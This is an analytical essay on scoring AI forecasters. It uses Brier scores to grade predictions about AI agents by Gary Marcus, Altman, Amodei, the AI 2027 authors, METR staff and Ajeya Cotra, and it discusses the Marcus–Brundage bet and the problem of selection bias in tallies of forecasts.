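Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including the one about agents. This gives him an average Brier score of 0.075 if "high confidence" meant 80%, and 0.055 if it meant 95%. If the agent prediction counts as wrong, the average is about 0.11 at either confidence level. These are very good scores, but they depend on accepting his grades for the other predictions, many of which were easy.

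He does record some misses in his review of earlier predictions. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, and that he had overstated his forecast that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment. He also gave himself credit for a November 2022 prediction that language models would not immediately make commercial assistants such as Amazon's Alexa much better, which he said still held at the end of 2024. But "immediately" sets no date, so a scorer couldn't have known when the forecast would expire.

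The 2026 list has much less to score on agents. The closest prediction is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. Marcus doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but the prediction is bolder than he made it sound, because several people in Taylor's collection did disagree, including Brundage, who expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. The prediction runs for another year, and AGI has no agreed definition. The prediction that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate is *unscoreable*, because it has no threshold for escalation. Marcus ended by predicting that his predictions would be less accurate this time, since the field had become more open to new ideas.

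### The bet with Brundage

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet on much firmer terms with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel that both accept will decide the outcome. A task counts if the panel judges it feasible at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system to do it. Ten separate systems, one per task, would not count. The bet excludes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

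Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If p is his probability of winning, he breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%

By accepting those odds, he implied that he was at least 91% sure. For Marcus, the same odds are worth taking if he has more than a 9% chance of winning, so they are very weak evidence of what he believes. Both men added a note asking readers not to infer his confidence from the odds. The money is also a weaker commitment than it looks, because both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

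On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 people answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The forecast gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%.

| Result | Brundage's score at 91% | Metaculus's score |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus wins | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Brundage wins | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The panel has yet to rule on any task. The evidence so far varies a great deal between them:

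| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Perhaps achieved by the end of 2025 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | Open |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partly shown |
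| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Open |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Partly shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Open, and depends on the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Open, and depends on the judges' taste |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries almost unaided | Open |
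| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The likeliest of the four hardest |

On games, Claude has finished a Pokémon game at about a child's pace and GPT-6 Astra has cleared nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, but agents lost every run of Slay the Spire 2 at the harder setting. A newer test, DiG-bench, comes close to what the bet requires. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 469* that each of its games has its own laws, and that players must discover both the rules and the objective by experiment. On code, the Bun port was more than fifty times longer than the bet requires, but Claude started from a working program instead of a description, and an engineer supervised it.

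The proof task became more exact after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all relying on results already in formal libraries or within a little further reading of them. Taylor recorded a separate bet in which Litt wagered that AI would not produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030, for at most $100,000 each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Such papers are still some way short of the "paradigm-shifting" discoveries in the bet that includes the proof task, but his concession shows how quickly a judgement about one of these tasks can go out of date.

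Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the panel rejects both the books and the screenplays, AI must succeed at every other task, including the Nobel-calibre discovery and those in which a few invented facts or bugs would mean failure, so Marcus still looks more likely to win. The bet itself gets no verdict until the panel decides.

### Why totals mislead

People who collect predictions tend to choose memorable ones. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but calls the collection a convenience sample. People who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI, so the sample doesn't measure how accurate forecasters are in general. Collections of critics' claims are biased the other way, toward predictions that underestimated AI. "LLMs can't plan" became famous because it was so sweeping, and sweeping claims are easier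 to refute. A more modest claim, such as a prediction in 2023 that agents would probably struggle with expense forms for another three years, would rarely be quoted.

Easy predictions distort a forecaster's overall score even when every prediction is counted. Suppose a forecaster makes ten hard predictions at 80% confidence and gets five right. The average Brier score is 0.34, which is poor. If the forecaster adds 40 safe predictions at 99%, all correct, the average improves to 0.07 and the share of correct predictions rises from 50% to 90%, although the forecaster knows no more than before.

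This is a reason to be cautious about the largest attempt to grade Marcus. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the GitHub user davegoldblatt (2026) had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them against the evidence as of March 2026. The models rated him more right than wrong on claims they could check, and most accurate when he was specific and technical. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, readers pointed out that no person had verified the verdicts. One argued that Marcus makes safe claims, such as that language models make mistakes, and attaches them to grand, unfalsifiable predictions of a crash. Another suggested giving him less credit for true claims that he used to support false ones. That would be worth trying, since the dataset seems to score every claim separately.

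A fairer method compares forecasters on the same items. If B is the forecaster's average Brier score and R is the average for a reference, such as a prediction market, then

skill = 1 − B/R

A positive result means the forecaster did better than the reference. On an easy item, both score close to zero, so neither beats the other by much. Marcus beats the market on the ten-task item by this measure. Most of his other predictions can't be compared this way because nobody recorded a market price or a survey at the time.

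Predictions that depend on the same fact are not separate successes. Four of Marcus's 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were that generative AI would remain unreliable, that it would hallucinate, that it would make reasoning errors, and that agents would be far from reliable. He was right on all four, as nobody found a way to make language models dependable that year. If someone had, he would probably have been wrong on all four, so his result is closer to one correct judgement than to four.

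The same effect makes it hard to estimate the odds of the bet. If each of the ten tasks had an even chance and they were independent, AI would manage eight or more only 5.5% of the time. If all ten depended on a single breakthrough that had an even chance of happening, the figure would be 50%. The real chance is somewhere between the two, because a model that stops inventing court cases will probably stop inventing facts in obituaries too, but may still write dull screenplays.

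## Forecasts that agents would succeed, scored by the same rules

Marcus was right that agents would be unreliable in 2025, but it is hard to judge how much credit he deserves without knowing how other forecasters did on the same question. Suppose a new ability arrives in the fifth year of a debate about it. A sceptic who says every January, with 90% confidence, that it won't arrive that year has an average Brier score of 0.17 after five years. An enthusiast who says with the same confidence that it will arrive has 0.65. The sceptic's score is much better, although neither of them knew when the ability would come. Someone who gave it a 20% chance every year would have scored 0.16.

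Predicting that something will not happen by a given date is usually safe. A fair test of the critics therefore compares them with people who predicted the opposite about the same systems and dates, and judges both groups' forecasts by the same rules on wording, standards and deadlines. A forecast that missed its date is *refuted* even if it came true later, though the length of the delay matters.

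### The optimists' reasons

The optimists' main argument is that agents have improved at a steady rate for years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents fail at long tasks mainly because they struggle to string actions together, and less because they lack the skill for any single step. On this view, the gradual improvement that took agents from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks should eventually take them to day-long tasks, and nobody has to identify the breakthrough that would make those possible.

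METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reported that by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the companies' computing. METR's estimate of the doubling time in November 2026 was still 3.6 months.

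Optimists also point to reasoning training, which works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, two easily checked fields where companies had focused their training. It found no acceleration on another measure, which gives models no outside tools. These results are a good reason to expect rapid gains in software, but a much weaker reason to expect them in tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as planning a wedding.

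A third reason for optimism is better scaffolds. Before he helped write the scenario AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo made a forecast whose entry for 2022 included what he called "bureaucracies". In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he equates them with today's agent scaffolds.

### Altman and Amodei on 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change companies' output. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times that AI would be able to do the work of "a PhD student or an early degree professional" in 2025 (quoted by Marcus). In March Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it.

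| | Altman on the workforce | Amodei on PhD-level work | Amodei on 90% of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | The first AI agents | "AI" | "AI" |
| Task | Joining the workforce | Whatever a PhD student or new professional can do | Writing code, at Anthropic or everywhere |
| Standard | A "material" change in companies' output | None | 90%, but of which lines? |
| Date | End of 2025 | End of 2025 | June to September 2025 |
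| Strength | "May" | "Is going to be" | "I think we'll be there" |

None of these sentences gives a mechanism, so a scorer can only borrow one from the optimists' general case.

Altman's forecast can't be scored because "may" doesn't specify a probability. If he meant a 10% chance and the event didn't happen, his Brier score would be 0.01, but if he meant 60%, it would be 0.36. A forecaster who says "may" can claim a success and excuse a failure. Marcus also hedged, with "except possibly in very narrow use cases", but he still described the kind of year that would have proved him wrong.

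Altman's forecast would have been wrong for most kinds of work in 2025, and doubtful for programming, if he had left out the word "may". The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. That revenue doesn't prove that agents increased output, and the same review mentions a METR trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

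Better evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. If AI assistance explains most of that acceleration, agents had materially changed at least one company's output within ten months of Altman's deadline. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

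In June 2025 Altman wrote that the year had already brought agents that do "real cognitive work". This is a weaker claim than the first forecast, that agents would change what companies produce, so it doesn't show that the first forecast came true. He also wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". That forecast has a date and a fairly clear meaning, and it came true. By August 2026, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, according to Planned Obsolescence. If "likely" means 60% to 90%, his score is between 0.16 and 0.01.

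Amodei's forecast about PhD-level work is *refuted* if it means doing the work. Two months after he made it, METR wrote that the best agents could not reliably handle "even relatively low-skill, computer-based work". At the end of 2025, agents still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The forecast looks better if it means answering hard questions, though that is only part of what a PhD student does. By the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics, was about 41%.

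### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code has a number and a deadline, but people still disagreed about whether it had come true. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), published a month after the deadline, applied the forecast only to Anthropic and counted code merged into shared projects. By that measure, AI was writing about 50% of the code. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company-wide share was also closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts that engineers run once and throw away.

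Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood Research objected less to the missed date than to Amodei's failure to admit it clearly, since he had an incentive to make progress look fast.

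Applying the forecast to Anthropic may not be the most generous reading. In a forum discussion headed *Dario Amodei*, a commenter argued that AI probably writes a larger share of code at companies doing routine work with many small variations than at Anthropic. Redwood Research thought the forecast looked substantially worse if it covered all professional programming. On either reading, the forecast is *refuted* for the date it gave.

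Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code probably came true at Anthropic, but late. Redwood Research expected the company to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast, which would be three to nine months late. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny had submitted 49 code changes in two days, all written by Claude. One engineer's output isn't a company average, but it fits that estimate. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei's main fault was oversimplifying, although the blogger had put the forecast in his calendar expecting to laugh at it a year later.

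Redwood Research estimated that Amodei gave his forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, assuming his median date was halfway through his three-to-six-month range. That makes his Brier score 0.42. Redwood Research also guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce.

The second half of the forecast, that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year, is *unscoreable* for the same reason as Altman's. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes an even vaguer prediction by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, that within a year AI would "probably … maybe" do half the development on one project.

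Anthropic has made one forecast that will be much easier to score, because it stated an expectation, a standard and a date. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research records. It defined this as intellectual ability "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". The forecast cannot be scored until early 2027 has passed, but METR found in November 2026 that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so meeting the standard across "most disciplines" looks difficult.

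### Promised products

Companies can keep a promise to launch an agent even if the agent doesn't work well. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Altman wrote that it would add "the ability to take actions on your behalf", but gave no date. OpenAI launched Operator eight months later, so it kept the promise in the sense that the product appeared.

Newport recounts a more specific forecast from January 2025, when OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world that year, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July. Weil was right if he meant a tool that attempts these jobs, but the agent's fourteen minutes with the drop-down menu suggest he was wrong if he meant one that people could rely on.

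Google described Project Astra, which it announced in 2024, as "on the way to building a universal AI assistant". In August 2025 Astra was available only to trusted testers on a waiting list. Google's description committed it to very little, because it set no deadline for building the assistant.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario describes AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027, and it includes numerical forecasts for earlier years. The group has reviewed its forecasts for 2025. The table adds the dates when the best OSWorld and SWE-bench results appeared.

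| Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | How late |
|---|---|---|
| 65% on OSWorld by mid-year | 61.4% on 29 September, 69.9% on 3 October | Weeks to three months |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 74.5% in the summer, 80.9% at the end of the year | At least six months |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | Reached by October | About four months |

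Of the two forecasts about agents, the OSWorld one came closer. In mid-2025, the forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found that agents were behind the forecast. A few months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that the August milestone had been reached in September, "late by weeks, not months". The score that clearly passed the milestone came from Agent S3, a scaffold that ran GPT-5 ten times and chose the best attempt. AI 2027 set no limit on attempts or cost, so the score counts, but it doesn't show that an agent would do as well on one try. The score also came from a repaired version of OSWorld, not the original tasks that the forecast was about.

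The group had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 percentage points in a few months, but they rose 2.5. The group estimated that progress on its quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something forecast for a year ahead takes about eighteen months. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven were about computing power, and the group didn't want those to dominate.

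AI 2027, one of the boldest forecasts of rapid progress, was closer to the critics on reliability. It predicted that the agents of 2025 would be "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", and that personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use. Both predictions were right. AI 2027 agreed with Marcus about 2025 but disagreed with him about what would follow.

AI 2027's forecasts for the end of 2026 look mixed. One was that AI would make progress in AI software research 1.9 times as fast. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) interprets METR's findings at Anthropic as a speed-up of about two times, which would put that forecast roughly on schedule. But a typical path at AI 2027's pace had agents completing three-week coding tasks (about 120 working hours) 80% of the time by then. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, and only at 50% success.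 The scenario is mainly about models inside the companies, which may be stronger, but the gap is large.

### Odds on the time horizon

In an informal poll in late 2025, ten or twelve METR staff gave odds on the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The record was then 2 hours 42 minutes. A doubling every seven months would have raised it to about ten hours, but the staff expected faster growth.

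| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Average probability | Position on 20 November | Provisional Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 16 hours | 68% | Yes, up to 27 hours | 0.10 |
| Above 32 hours | 29% | No | 0.08 |

These scores are good, but the outcome is less certain than it appears in the table. The poll assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure, and the staff gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. As METR later warned, the old tasks proved unreliable above 16 hours, which is the lower of the two thresholds. The 27-hour figure from Kinniment and colleagues comes from new tasks. If the human completion times behind it are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for the older set, the true figure could be between 12 and 62 hours, and either answer in the table could be wrong.

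Cotra made a similar forecast in mid-January 2026, before she had seen any of that year's models. Her median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Planned Obsolescence). Six weeks later she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by December (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

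The published figure is much closer to her January forecast than to her March one, which was too high by a factor of about four. She may still have been right to change her mind, since she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon, and the new tasks are not the ones she was forecasting about. But both forecasts still count, and her record would look excellent with only the January one and much worse with only the March one.

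### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra's January post also contained five pairs of tasks. In each pair, she gave AI an 80% chance of doing one task and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. She graded them on 13 August with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes disagreed. The table scores the ten forecasts as if the year had ended that day. The strict reading counts a task only if an AI had clearly done it. The generous reading also counts the three doubtful cases (the party, the visual novel and the research paper).

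| Task | Probability | Position in August | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | 80% | Unclear | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but on track | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel (a story game) | 80% | Probably done | 0.64 | 0.04 |
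| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far off | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Make an excellent text game or visual novel | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 | 0.04 |
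| Write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theory venue | 20% | Ambiguous | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The generous average is exactly what Cotra should expect if her probabilities were right. It is generous to the AI systems, which can hurt her score, because a success on a task she thought unlikely makes it worse. Depending on how the doubtful cases are decided, her score ranges from 0.10 at best to 0.28 at worst, and 0.28 is worse than she would get by saying 50% to everything. If an AI makes the four-minute video before the end of the year, the generous average falls to 0.10.

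The doubtful cases show how hard it is to write a forecast that needs no interpretation. Fable judged that an agent had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone publishing it, and Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol but left the item open, because an agent might be able to organise a party with more set-up and expense than anyone wants to take on. For the video, the best examples the models found were simple scenes, such as fish swimming.

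Cotra's forecast about the paper was harder to judge. Agents had solved real open problems, but several people told her that an agent couldn't explain its results well enough to write the whole paper. She decided her forecast had been "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. Litt conceded his bet about number theory papers the same month, which supports her judgment.

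Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games and game design were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although no AI had yet organised a wedding. She noted that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI, so the list may overstate progress in general.

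### Which way each camp was wrong

A survey of 421 people, taken around the end of 2024, offers a broader comparison than any list of famous forecasts. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was mostly optimistic. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
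|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They were close on two of the four benchmarks, clearly too low on Cybench, and too low by almost half on revenue. Cotra, who came third, also overestimated most of the benchmarks and underestimated revenue. Over one year, the forecasts of people who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those of people who expected them later.

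Together with the forecasts above, the survey suggests that each camp made different mistakes about different things:

| Kind of claim | Critics | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | Too low on planning and computer use | Mostly close; too high on SWE-bench in 2025, too low on mathematics in 2026 |
| Reliability | Right about 2025, and still right about unsupervised professional work | Executives too early; AI 2027 right |
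| Economic effect | Marcus too low on investment | Executives too early on companies' output; the survey too low on revenue, AI 2027 nearly right |

The executives and the survey could be wrong in opposite directions about economic effects because revenue measures what customers pay for AI, while output measures what they produce with it, and companies often buy a technology long before they learn to use it well.

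Which side did better also depended on the time span. Over periods of a few months in 2025, betting against the optimists was safer because their milestones tended to arrive late. Over two or three years, the critics did worse because reasoning training removed limits that some of them had called permanent. But Cotra's milestones for 2026 came sooner than she expected, so optimists are not always too early.

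Some of the critics' long-term losses come from the form of their claims. A claim that agents will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right, while the reverse is true of a claim that they will eventually do it. Over a long enough period, such claims would favour the optimists even if neither side knew anything, so only forecasts with dates give a fair comparison.

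This sample is too small to rank the forecasters. If two people make ten forecasts each, with an even chance of being right on every one, one of them will finish at least three ahead 26% of the time by luck alone. The famous forecasts about agents in 2025 are also nearly a single forecast, since Altman, Amodei and Weil were all right or wrong depending on whether that year's models became dependable. All three were selling the products they made predictions about, and people remember their predictions because they were bold.

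A fairer sample would include every forecast someone made before anyone knew the results. The State of AI Report, which an investor publishes annually, comes closer to this because it graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Marcus gave himself 16 out of 17 for 2025, but the two records can't be compared without knowing how hard the questions were. The report also gives no probabilities for its forecasts, and its publisher grades them.

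The sample suggests that a forecaster's record on one kind of claim is a weak reason to trust them on another. Survey respondents came closer on most benchmarks than on revenue, while AI 2027 was nearly right about revenue and much too high on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 and Marcus both predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025, though they forecast very different futures.
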